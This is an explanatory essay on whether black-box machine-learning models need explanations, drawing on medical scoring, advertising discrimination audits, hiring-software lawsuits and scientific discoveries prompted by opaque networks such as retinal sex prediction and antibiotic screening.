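# When explainability is not needed: the case for trusting black-box models

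## What a black box is and what an explanation of it would be

A black-box model is a computer model whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Many of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read medical scans, forecast risks or sort scientific data are black boxes. Computer scientists, philosophers and physicians disagree about when anyone should rely on them. One side holds that good test results can justify using a model that nobody can explain. The materials scientist Elizabeth Holm defended a version of this view in 2019, for cases where errors do little harm, where the black box gives the best results available, or where it prompts new ideas. Opponents of this view reply that a doctor, a judge or the person affected needs to know how the model produced its output, or that serious decisions call for models simple enough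 to follow. Much of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means and what people need it for.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes one that takes in a chest X-ray and outputs a probability that the patient has pneumonia. The system is old, but the steps used to build it are still the usual ones.

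Rajpurkar and colleagues used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, which other researchers had labelled with a program that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. They divided the patients at random, using 98,637 images for training, 6,351 for tuning and 420 for testing. No patient appeared in more than one group, because the network might otherwise have done well on a second X-ray of the same chest by matching it to the first.

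The network itself is a chain of arithmetic 121 layers long, full of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. The program takes 16 images, computes a probability p of pneumonia for each, and compares it with the label by means of a penalty called the loss:

- for an image with pneumonia, loss = −w₊ · log p
- for an image without it, loss = −w₋ · log (1 − p)

If an image shows pneumonia and the network gives it a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 times w₊. At a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3 times w₊. The two multipliers make the few positive images in the collection count for as much in total as the many negative ones. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. It changes each weight slightly in that direction and goes on to the next 16 images. After many rounds, the makers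 keep the version with the lowest loss on the tuning images, and only then run the test.

Nobody writes down a rule for recognising pneumonia at any point in this procedure. The makers can print out every weight, but they still cannot follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that if such a program were halted midway, no person could account for its state, reconstruct the previous one or predict the next. This is because people can hold only a few things in mind at once, calculate slowly and make mistakes.

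Unlimited time to read a medical model's weights would not be enough to understand it, because a weight in the fortieth layer does not stand for a symptom or an organ. Creel observes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a complex system contains all the information needed to produce its output, but not always as reasons that even a highly skilled person could understand.

### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

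People call systems opaque for other reasons too. In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) describes Jenna Burrell's distinction between three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep the system's workings secret, the user may lack the training to understand them, or the system may be too complex for anyone, including its makers, to follow.

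A court can remedy secrecy by ordering a company to disclose its formula, and a doctor who cannot read code can ask a colleague who can. Neither step helps with CheXNet, which is opaque because it is complex. Durán and Jongsma, like Creel, set aside secrecy and lack of training and deal with complexity, which is also what the defence of black boxes is about.

The literature does not always distinguish models that are secret from models that are too complicated to understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the best-known critic of black boxes, applies the term to both in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). One of her main examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Some of her objections to COMPAS concern trade secrecy, and a defender of deep networks could agree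 with them.

### A risk score and a heat map

An interpretable model is one simple enough that people can follow the very calculation that produces its output. Hospital doctors use one for pneumonia, called CURB65, to estimate the risk of death. NICE's *Quality statement 1*, a standard from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, sets it out in full. The patient gets one point for each of these:

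- confusion
- blood urea nitrogen over 7 mmol per litre
- 30 or more breaths per minute
- low blood pressure (below 90 systolic, or 60 or less diastolic)
- age 65 or over

A total of 0 or 1 means a risk of death below 3%, a total of 2 means 3 to 15%, and 3 or more means above 15%. A clear-headed woman of 72 with normal urea and blood pressure who is breathing 32 times a minute scores 2. Her doctor can see that the points come from her age and breathing rate, and that new confusion would move her into the highest band. The doctor can also see whether the score leaves out something they know about her, and NICE tells clinicians to use their own judgement together with CURB65.

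A model built by machine learning can be interpretable. *BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring* describes 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk of seizures that researchers built by applying machine learning to 5,427 long recordings of patients' brain activity. A doctor can work out the score in her head by adding two points for one kind of brief rhythmic burst and one point for each of five other findings. A total of 0 means a 5% risk and a total of 3 means 50%. Conversely, a model written by hand can be impossible to interpret, since people can follow five if-then rules but not a million. Interpretability therefore depends on the size and form of the finished model, whether or not a machine produced it. Rudin adds that no single definition of interpretability can fit every field, since a form that suits a table of blood values may not suit a photograph.

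A post hoc explanation leaves the black box as it is and uses a separate method to account for its output afterwards. Rajpurkar and colleagues did this for CheXNet with heat maps. The last layers of the network contain coarse grids, each recording how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Every grid has a weight for pneumonia. The method multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the results, enlarges the sum to the size of the X-ray and overlays it in colour. In one patient with pneumonia in two places, the coloured areas fell on the left lower and right upper lobes, where a radiologist would have pointed.

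That is reassuring, but the map shows only which places in the image weighed most, not what the patterns there were or how the network arrived at them. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same.

A heat map can also highlight the wrong place when the model's answer is right. *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) includes an X-ray on which the model correctly reported fluid around the lung, but the heat map highlighted an unexpected area. It is impossible to tell from the map alone whether the model relied on something irrelevant or the map misrepresented a sound calculation. CURB65 avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation itself.

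### Explaining the model and explaining the disease

With a perfect account of CheXNet's arithmetic, a doctor would know why the network output 0.9 for a patient, but not how the patient caught pneumonia, which germ is responsible or which drug will clear it. Rudin likewise notes that "explanation" in her field refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

The CURB65 score for pneumonia is completely open, but it doesn't explain the disease. Patients get a point for raised urea because it helps to predict death. Studying the score can't show whether lowering their urea would save any of them.

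Whether a person wants an explanation of the model or of the phenomenon it is used to study depends on the task. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, suggest that a list of the features that influenced a prediction may be enough for telling a patient about a risk. To justify a treatment, they argue, a doctor needs an account of the mechanism or of what would happen if she intervened. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, have wanted both kinds of explanation. Their equipment detects 600 million collisions a second and keeps about 100. Creel reports that when they considered using deep learning to choose which collisions to keep, some worried that they could not check why the network threw a collision away, and others doubted that it would give them much insight into new physics.

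### Validation

If nobody can inspect how a model reaches its outputs, the natural alternative is to measure how accurate they are. Validation means measuring a model's performance on cases it wasn't trained on. (Machine-learning researchers use the word differently when they call the images used for tuning a "validation set".) Some forms of validation are stronger than others.

Internal validation tests a model on held-out cases from the same source as the training cases. CheXNet was tested this way, on 420 images from the same collection as its training images. External validation uses patients from elsewhere. Even a simple rule can perform much worse on new patients. In 1987 the British Thoracic Society derived a forerunner of CURB65 from 511 patients, using only urea, breathing rate and blood pressure. The rule identified 87.5% of the patients in that group who died, but when Farr and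 colleagues tried it on 245 other patients in 1991, it identified 70% of those who died, according to the systematic review *Risk Prediction Models for Mortality in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*.

Prospective validation, in the sense that matters most here, means testing the model on new patients in real use. Hildt describes a black-box model that analyses emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it identified significantly more arrests than the human dispatchers had. Researchers then ran a randomised trial on live calls, and dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than dispatchers without them. Medical reviews often use "prospective" more loosely. *Prognostic factors and prediction models for hospitalisation and all-cause mortality in adults*, a review of scores for chest infections, applies the word to studies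 that enrolled patients and then followed them over time, which can happen without any doctor acting on the score.

The review of pneumonia rules gives only percentages for the 1991 test, so the whole numbers below are a reconstruction that matches the test's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. But they add up to 242 patients, not 245, and give an overall accuracy of 83.1%, where the review reports 82.3%.

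| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flagged as high risk | 14 | 35 | 49 |
| Rule did not flag | 6 | 187 | 193 |
| Total | 20 | 222 | 242 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Here the condition is death, and the rule flagged 14 of the 20 patients who died, so its sensitivity is 70%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 187 of 222, or 84.2%. Both figures are calculated from patients' outcomes, which the doctor at the bedside does not yet know. She knows only whether the rule has flagged the patient, so she needs the predictive values. Of the 49 flagged patients, 14 died, a positive predictive value of 28.6%. Of the 193 cleared patients, 187 lived, a negative predictive value of 96.9%.

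Predictive values depend on how common the condition is, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In this group about 8% died. Among 1,000 milder cases of whom 10 will die, the same rule would flag 7 of those 10 and about 156 survivors, so its positive predictive value would fall to about 4%. A hospital therefore can't tell from a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 84% alone how often an alarm will be correct on its own wards.

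It also matters what a study takes as the truth. Death is easy to establish, but pneumonia on an X-ray is harder. Rajpurkar and colleagues had four radiologists read the 420 test images, then scored each radiologist and the network by agreement with the other readers. They used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number from 0 to 1. The network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The difference was statistically significant, but the scores measure only agreement among readers, because the scoring used no laboratory results.

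### Three things that "not needed" can mean

The claim that a black box needs no explanation may be about believing its output, about acting on it, or about what the person affected can demand, and it can be true in one of these senses but false in another.

If a system has been right about nearly all of many similar patients, that record is a reason to believe it about the next one, and Durán and Jongsma hold that such reliability can be reason enough. They think a physician needs a justified belief to be justified in acting, but that she must also deliberate about what is desirable for this patient. This further requirement does not obviously require seeing inside the network. Sune Holm (a different author from Elizabeth Holm) distinguishes two positions, the Validation View and the Explanation View, which differ on whether a clinician needs to see inside an opaque system before relying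 on it.

Acting on a prediction can also require less evidence than believing it. Of the 49 flagged patients in the table, 35 survived, so a doctor who believed each would die would usually have been wrong. She could still sensibly have watched all 49 more closely, because extra monitoring is a small burden compared with a missed death.

Someone can hold that neither a judge nor a doctor needs an explanation to believe a well-tested model, and also that a defendant has a right to one. The judge might have good statistical grounds to believe a risk score and act on it, but the defendant may be the only person in the room who can spot that a clerk entered his record wrongly. Rudin reports that typing errors in the data for COMPAS have sometimes determined the outcome of bail decisions. A score can do well in validation across thousands of defendants and still be wrong about one of them because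 of such an error.

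## Elizabeth Holm's argument and the case of cheap errors

Elizabeth Holm, then at Carnegie Mellon University, defended black boxes in a two-page article in *Science* in April 2019. She had informally surveyed her colleagues in the physical sciences and engineering about why they avoided methods such as deep learning, which trains many-layered networks like CheXNet. A substantial majority said the main reason was that they did not know how to interpret the results.

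Holm grants that this is an important objection, because scientists and engineers are supposed to understand why things happen as well as predict them. An engineer and an AI system might both learn to predict whether a bridge will collapse, but only the engineer can explain the prediction with physical models that other people can check, so she asks whose bridge we would rather cross.

Even so, she thinks her colleagues are too quick to reject black boxes altogether. Scientists and engineers base many of their own decisions on judgment and experience, and neuroscientists have as much trouble explaining the brain as computer scientists have explaining networks. People routinely accept each other's conclusions without fully understanding where they came from. This comparison shows that a missing explanation does not rule out a source of answers. It doesn't show that a network has earned the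 trust people give an experienced colleague, whose record they may know and whom they can question. Elizabeth Holm uses it only to open the question of when a black box is good enough, and she gives three cases:

- A wrong answer costs little compared with the value of a right one.
- The black box produces the best results available, even if errors are costly. Her examples are reading mammograms and, eventually, driving cars.
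- The black box prompts new ideas, as when a network identified patients' sex from images of the retina and researchers set out to learn how male and female retinas differ.

Holm cautions that the first two cases assume an ideal black box and a user who can compute the costs and say unambiguously which results are best. Real systems may be biased, fail on unfamiliar cases or be easy to fool. Working out the costs means weighing economic, individual, social and ethical considerations, and people will disagree about how to weigh them. The two problems can also compound, since a biased model may have costs that its user never counts. Finally, a black box cannot supply causes or understanding, such as why the bridge fell, and for these Holm directs readers to human intelligence and interpretable AI.

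### Advertisements and microscope images

Elizabeth Holm's standard example of cheap errors is targeted advertising. The vendor loses little by showing an advertisement to someone who doesn't want it and may gain a lot by showing it to someone who does.

Her other example comes from her own field, materials science. Researchers photograph a material's internal structure under a microscope, then need to identify which pixels belong to which object. A person usually does this task, called segmentation, by drawing around each object by hand. The work is so slow that people design doctoral theses and factory quality checks to need as little of it as possible. A trained network can do it accurately, though not perfectly, and a few disputed pixels matter little compared with the hours saved.

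Segmentation suits her argument especially well because anyone can lay the network's outlines over the original picture and see where they are wrong. The errors do little harm partly because they are easy to find. But it matters whether they are random or all lean the same way. Suppose a network trims one pixel from the edge of every round particle, and the particles are 20 pixels across. Each will measure 18 pixels across and lose 19% of its area. Few pixels are wrong in any one image, yet every measurement of area is too low, and averaging over a thousand images won't help. Comparing the network's areas with hand-drawn ones would reveal the problem, even if no one could explain how the network draws its outlines.

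### Whether the model or the decision needs explaining

Two years earlier, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) gave two conditions under which a system needs no explanation. Either unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or people have studied the problem and validated the system in real applications so well that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting, and aircraft collision avoidance systems.

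These conditions are stricter than Elizabeth Holm's. She weighs the harm from an error against the benefit of a right answer, so a tool whose errors are fairly harmful can qualify if the benefits are much larger. Doshi-Velez and Kim's first condition does not take benefits into account. A mid-air collision is about as harmful as an error can be, so collision avoidance must qualify under their second condition, which requires a record of real use. Holm's second case requires only that the black box be the best option available, and that option may have had little testing.

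Doshi-Velez and Kim also argue that other systems need explaining when the problem given to the machine is incomplete, meaning that its makers could not write down everything they cared about. They distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, which engineers can calculate, as when they are unsure where a missile is. If a medical system aims only to lower cholesterol and ignores whether patients will keep taking the drug, an explanation might reveal the omission, but the system's accuracy at predicting cholesterol will not.

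In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher Robbins (2019) argues that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. He thinks requiring all AI to be explicable is as misguided as requiring it of all children. For example, banks use machine learning to spot fraudulent card payments. A false alarm locks the card until the customer confirms the payment, which is annoying, but Robbins sees no reason to ask for more than good performance.

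He is less permissive than Elizabeth Holm when errors are serious. He thinks some decisions, such as refusing a loan, require an explanation, and he would not let an opaque model make them, however accurate it is. He also doesn't think explainable AI would help. To judge whether an explanation of a refusal is acceptable, a bank employee must already know which considerations are acceptable. He argues that the bank could then write those considerations into an ordinary program and do without machine learning.

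This last step needs more support, because people can often recognise an acceptable consideration without knowing how much weight to give it. The seizure score 2HELPS2B uses only six findings, all of which a neurologist can check, but its developers still needed machine learning and thousands of recordings to decide how many points each finding should get.

Robbins also underestimates some harms. He counts software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest as harmless, because if it misses one, the caller is no worse off than without it. In a footnote, he concedes that dispatchers might come to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that there is no cardiac arrest. He considers classifying moles low-risk because a positive result leads only to a biopsy, but a false negative could leave a cancer untreated. His general point still holds, but applying it requires someone to trace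 what happens after each kind of error, including errors that lead to no visible action.

### When an explanation is worth its price

Neither Elizabeth Holm nor Robbins puts numbers on "cheap", but simple arithmetic makes the idea more exact. Suppose a right output gains B, a wrong one costs C, and ignoring the output gains and costs nothing. If the chance of being right is p, using the output yields pB − (1 − p)C on average. This is above zero when

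p > C / (B + C)

Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit B of a right output is 10. If the loss from a wrong output is 0.01, it is worth acting on any output with more than a 0.1% chance of being right. If the loss is 100, the chance must exceed about 91%.

Now suppose the model is right 95% of the time and its makers can add explanations. These let users catch 20% of the errors, but they also lead users to reject 2% of the correct outputs, because some explanations of correct outputs look unconvincing. In 1,000 outputs, users catch 10 of the 50 errors and reject 19 of the 950 correct outputs. Rejecting the correct outputs loses 19 × 10 = 190 and catching the errors saves 10 × C, so the explanations are worth adding only if C is above 19.

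| Cost of an error (C) | Chance of being right needed to act | Value of 1,000 outputs, unexplained | Value of 1,000 outputs, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 9,500 | 9,310 |
| 100 | 90.9% | 4,500 | 5,310 |
| 200 | 95.2% | −500 | 1,310 |

If each error costs 0.01 units, catching ten saves only 0.1 units, so the explanations are a waste. If each error costs 100 units, the explanations add 810 units, but the model is still well worth using without them. A black box can therefore be good enough to use even though an explanation would improve on it. If each error costs 200 units, the model is worth using only with explanations.

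The table assigns no cost to explanations, and counting the time people spend reading them would raise the break-even point. The catch rate matters more. If users caught only one of the 50 errors and still rejected 19 correct outputs, an error would have to cost more than 190 for the explanations to be worthwhile. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models (2016)* also argues, without figures, that interpretation can be costly and prone to error because people have to do it, and that it isn't always necessary.

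### Cheap for the vendor

The value of C in this arithmetic depends on whose losses it includes. Elizabeth Holm explicitly assesses the cost of an unwanted advertisement from the vendor's point of view. An advertising system can also fail to show an advertisement to someone who would have wanted it. The loss is trivial if the advertisement is for shoes, but a person who isn't shown one for a job or a flat may lose an opportunity without ever learning that it existed.

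*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019), which appeared in the same month as her article, reported experiments on who sees such advertisements on Facebook. An advertiser chooses an audience and a budget. Whenever someone in that audience could see an advertisement, the platform runs an automatic auction among advertisers, favouring advertisements that it predicts will interest that person. Ali and colleagues wanted to know whether the auction could skew who saw an advertisement even when the advertiser had chosen the audience even-handedly.

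The researchers placed advertisements for eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, and linked them to real vacancies. All ran for the same 24 hours, with the same target audience and bidding strategy, so competition from other advertisers could not account for differences between them. The researchers estimated the racial make-up of the audiences from public voter records. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs with taxi companies. Among housing advertisements, white users made up an estimated 27% of the audience for luxury rentals and 49% for cheap houses to buy.

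Ali and colleagues do not claim that every advertisement for lumberjacks would be skewed in this way, or that skew is always wrong. Their advertisement for a list of country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, while the one for a list of hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13% white, and they accept that one could see this as the system working as intended. They consider jobs and housing different because American law prohibits discrimination in advertising them.

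The system may not even have made an error in the usual sense. If men click more often on advertisements for lumber jobs, a model that predicted clicks perfectly would still show those advertisements mostly to men. A woman who wanted such a job would lose out, and the vendor's accounts would not show her loss. This case fits Doshi-Velez and Kim's idea of an incomplete problem better than it fits their list of systems that need no explanation, which includes ad servers. The platform used its model to predict interest, and distributing opportunities fairly was not part of the task.

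In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held Facebook responsible for showing advertisements for "typically female professions" mainly to women. Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, according to Dotto in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

Elizabeth Holm's caveats allow for this, since she lists unfairness among the hidden harms of a biased model. But her example of advertising is too broad. It includes advertisements for both shoes and jobs, and only some of these meet her condition when harms to the people who see or don't see them are counted.

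### Repeated errors and new uses

Individually cheap errors can add up. If a system produces a billion outputs and 5% are wrong at a cost of 0.01 each, the errors cost 500,000. But the system's benefits grow at the same rate, so scale alone doesn't change whether it is worth using. How the errors are spread matters more.

Suppose a qualified man applies for 100 jobs, and each employer's software has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If the employers use systems that err independently, he can expect about five wrongful rejections and will hardly notice them. If they all use the same model and it is wrong about him, he may be rejected for all 100 jobs. The average error rate can be 5% in both cases, so overall accuracy does not reveal the difference.

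A lawsuit in California raises this possibility. Derek Mobley alleges that he was rejected for more than 100 positions at companies that used Workday's screening software, sometimes within minutes or in the middle of the night. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Mondaq's *AI On The Layoff List* (2026) reports Workday's estimate that its tools had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. At that scale, one supplier's mistakes could affect a great many people, although the figure includes well-founded rejections and the court has not decided whether the tools discriminated.

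A tool can also move from a harmless use to a serious one. A dashboard that counts how often employees use an AI assistant matters little if a manager uses it to decide how many licences to buy. In July 2026, 26 employees sued Meta, claiming that it had used such counts, along with productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, emails and browser histories, to help choose whom to lay off. The plaintiffs say the scores counted against people on medical or family leave, who produce no keystrokes. Meta told Reuters that people, not AI, had made the decisions (*Meta used AI to target workers with medical conditions for layoffs*, 2026).

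Whatever the court finds, the claim illustrates how an error can become far more harmful while the software stays the same. In the earlier arithmetic, raising C from 0.01 to 100 raised the required chance of being right from 0.1% to 91%. Robbins's view handles this well in principle, because whether anyone is owed an explanation has to be reconsidered for each new decision, but in practice somebody has to notice that the decision is new. The 2016 article on visual analytics lists face recognition and chess as applications where people can reasonably build, test and use a model without interpreting it. That is plausible when face recognition is used to sort holiday photographs, but much less so when it is used to identify a suspect.

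### Auditing outcomes

A defender of black boxes can accept all these problems and still deny that explanations are the remedy. Ali and colleagues discovered the skew without access to Facebook's code, by buying advertisements and counting who saw them. They also learned something about its cause by making pictures aimed at men or at women about 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When the advertisements ran across the United States, the audience was about 60% men for the hidden "male" pictures and about 45% men for the hidden "female" ones. Viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the pictures automatically.

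Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, defends this approach in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She was responding to a paper by academic researchers who argued that auditors need to see inside a system. Her audits use all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. She says an auditor's job is to establish whether something is going wrong, and whoever repairs the system can find the faulty part. The researchers had objected that a model with flawed reasoning might still pass tests for discrimination. O'Neil replies that the reasoning doesn't matter as long as the model keeps passing, though she would want a battery of tests.

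Much then depends on what the tests measure, as Meta's attempt to correct the skew shows. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta built a system that adjusts its bids for housing advertisements, and it later extended this to jobs and credit. The settlement compares an advertisement's eligible audience with its actual showings. If men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's recent ad views, but 40% of the showings go to men and 60% to women, the "variance" is 10%, the share of showings that would have to move from women to men to restore the balance. Meta must keep the gender variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times.

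Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that this target counts showings, not people. Meta could meet it by showing the same advertisement five times to the same men, or by showing it to fewer women, which would help nobody. To measure the correction's effect, the researchers bought pairs of identical advertisements, one with the correction and one without. The correction reduced the variance, but the corrected advertisements reached fewer different people and cost more for each person reached. An alternative that split the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system, at a lower cost.

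Both the original problem and the flaw in its remedy were therefore found from outside the model. This strongly supports the view that these harms need to be measured, and that explaining the network's arithmetic is not essential. But an auditor has to think of the right group and outcome to test. One who compared only men with women, or Black with white employees, could miss a penalty for medical leave. The plaintiffs in the Meta case suspected such a penalty because of what they believed went into the scores. Disclosing a black box's inputs would therefore help auditors choose their tests, even if no one could follow its calculation.

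Outside audits also depend on access to the right data. Someone who checks a single employer's records will not see that the same applicant has been rejected by a hundred others. Even the official review of Meta's correction has this weakness. Meta proposes and pays the reviewing firm, with the Justice Department's consent, and the firm works from totals that Meta supplies. According to Imana and colleagues, it receives no information about costs.

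## Black boxes as a source of ideas to be checked

In Elizabeth Holm's third case, the black box's output starts an inquiry that people finish by other methods, so nobody has to believe the output or act on it. Researchers completed such an inquiry after a network identified patients' sex from photographs of the retina.

### Discovery and justification

Duede (2022) turns this idea into a general argument in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*. Philosophers have long distinguished how someone comes by an idea (the context of discovery) from the reasons for accepting it (the context of justification). A mathematician may get a conjecture from a dream, but only a proof makes it a theorem. Duede thinks opacity is a problem when the network's output is itself the finding, because the reasons for accepting it would then lie inside the network, where nobody can evaluate them. But an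 output can also point researchers towards a hypothesis that they then justify in some other way. Because that justification does not rely on the network, the network's opacity cannot weaken it.

Duede defends only some uses of black boxes. He accepts that opacity can raise reasonable doubt about a medical diagnosis, and he thinks a good record on test cases usually falls short of what a scientific discipline requires. On this point he is stricter than Durán and Jongsma.

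His clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. A knot here is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians describe it by quantities that stay the same however the loop is bent. Some of these quantities come from geometry and others from algebra, and mathematicians suspected a connection between the two kinds but could not say what it was. In 2021 researchers trained a network to predict one algebraic quantity, the signature σ, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, where guessing would have given 25%. They then measured how strongly the network's error responded to a small change in each input, and three inputs stood out. From these the mathematicians built a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured how it was related to σ. They found counterexamples to their first version and corrected it. The resulting theorem says that there is a constant c such that, for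 every knot of a large class called hyperbolic,

|2σ − slope| ≤ c · vol / inj³

where vol and inj are two more geometric measurements. The theorem has a proof, and the proof would be just as good if the network had never existed.

Measuring each input's influence looks a lot like explaining the network, an objection Duede anticipates. He replies that the inputs were never opaque, that the researchers could have found the three important ones by trying combinations, and that the proof does not depend on how they found them. This is a good answer about justification, but explanations can still help with discovery, as this one did by shortening the search.

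His other example has no such step. A neural network predicted where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.583 for the best existing theory. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Because the forecasts could have been wrong, this counted as a discovery about earthquakes only if a theory using those quantities predicted real aftershocks better than the old theory, as Duede says it did.

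### Sex in photographs of the retina

Elizabeth Holm had in mind a 2017 study by Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, published in a journal in 2018. They trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999. In the larger group, the predicted age was off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 for guessing the average age for everyone. Predicted systolic blood pressure was off by about 11 mmHg, compared with 15 for guessing the average. The AUC was 0.71 for smoking and 0.97 for sex. For body mass index, the network did only slightly better than guessing the average. It predicted heart attacks and similar events within five years about as well as a standard European risk score (AUC 0.70 against 0.72), but the test group had only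 150 such events.

Earlier scans had suggested that male and female retinas differ in thickness, so Elizabeth Holm exaggerates slightly when she writes that nobody had noticed differences between them before. The surprise was that an ordinary photograph of the retina was enough to tell the sexes apart so well.

Poplin and colleagues also made heat maps. When the task was predicting sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They made the maps with smaller, less accurate networks, so the maps did not describe the network that had scored 0.97. The maps also did not show how the disc differed between men and women.

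The accuracy figure shows that the photographs contain information about sex, but not necessarily that the retinas do. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) reports that ophthalmologists' guesses about the source ranged from the layout of the blood vessels to traces of mascara. The mascara suggestion was whimsical, but a network that predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the outside of the eye was responding partly to eye makeup. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) found this, in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, by building a program that redraws an image with one feature made stronger or weaker, to see which features change a network's answer.

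Dieck and colleagues trained their own network, which identified sex with 82.9% accuracy, and used it to test some of the guesses. One was that the network detected a patchwork of cells that arises in women because each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and therefore lack this patchwork, but the network still classified 33 of 36 of them as female, so the researchers rejected the idea. They then covered small parts of the photographs with grey squares to see which ones changed the answer. The area around the optic disc mattered most, and by studying it they found that the angles between blood vessels differed between the sexes. Yamashita and colleagues, in an earlier paper of the same title, had reached a similar conclusion from existing knowledge of the eye's anatomy, and could identify sex with 77.9% accuracy from features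 that people can assess.

In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues in Vancouver kept discovery separate from justification. They trained a network, then used heat maps and artificially exaggerated "male" and "female" retinas only to suggest what might differ between the sexes. From these suggestions they chose 14 measures. Nine differed between men and women in 100 new photographs, and five of those nine differed again in another 400. The table shows four of the nine, with the size of each difference in standard deviations.

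| Measure | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions between blood vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Brightness of the ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the centre | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |

After 100 photographs, the area of the optic disc would have looked like a convincing discovery, with a p-value below 0.0001. Even the confirmed differences are small. A randomly chosen man would have more vessel junctions than a randomly chosen woman about 58% of the time. The confirmation is also weaker than it could be, because all 500 photographs came from one hospital, the 400 used for confirmation came from only 297 patients, and two of the five results only just reached statistical significance.

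Delavari and colleagues say that these are the differences their network uses. Their measurements don't establish this, since the team measured eyes and not the network's calculation. But the anatomical finding doesn't depend on whether the claim about the network is true, which is what we would expect from Duede's argument.

People could also learn to use the findings. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) reports that 26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts could not tell the sexes apart at first. After training on the new features, both groups were right about 66% of the time. People averaged only 54% in an earlier online quiz that Dieck and colleagues built around vessel angles. The best networks are still far more accurate, so much of what they detect remains unidentified.

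A drop in a network's accuracy can also provide ideas. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) found that their network's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another hospital. At that hospital, accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% for eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. This suggests that the network relies on the fovea, and getting that idea didn't require an explanation of the network.

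### Two searches for antibiotics

Black-box models can also lead to discoveries of more practical use than retinal sex differences, such as a new antibiotic. For *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Jonathan Stokes and colleagues tested 2,335 chemicals to see which ones stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and about 5% did. They trained a network on the results and used it to score some 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates. They tested 99 of the most promising in the laboratory, and 51 worked. One of these, once studied as a diabetes treatment, had a chemical structure unlike that of ordinary antibiotics. The researchers named it halicin and, without knowing why the network had scored it highly, showed that it killed a wide range of bacteria and cured infections in mice.

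Felix Wong and colleagues, an overlapping group, added explanations in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023). They trained networks on 39,312 chemicals and used them to score about 12 million more for activity against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and for harm to human cells. They then searched each promising molecule for a smaller piece that would score highly by itself. Of the 283 compounds they tested, those containing these pieces were more likely to work. One family of compounds found this way acted against MRSA, a drug-resistant form of the bacterium, and reduced infections in mice.

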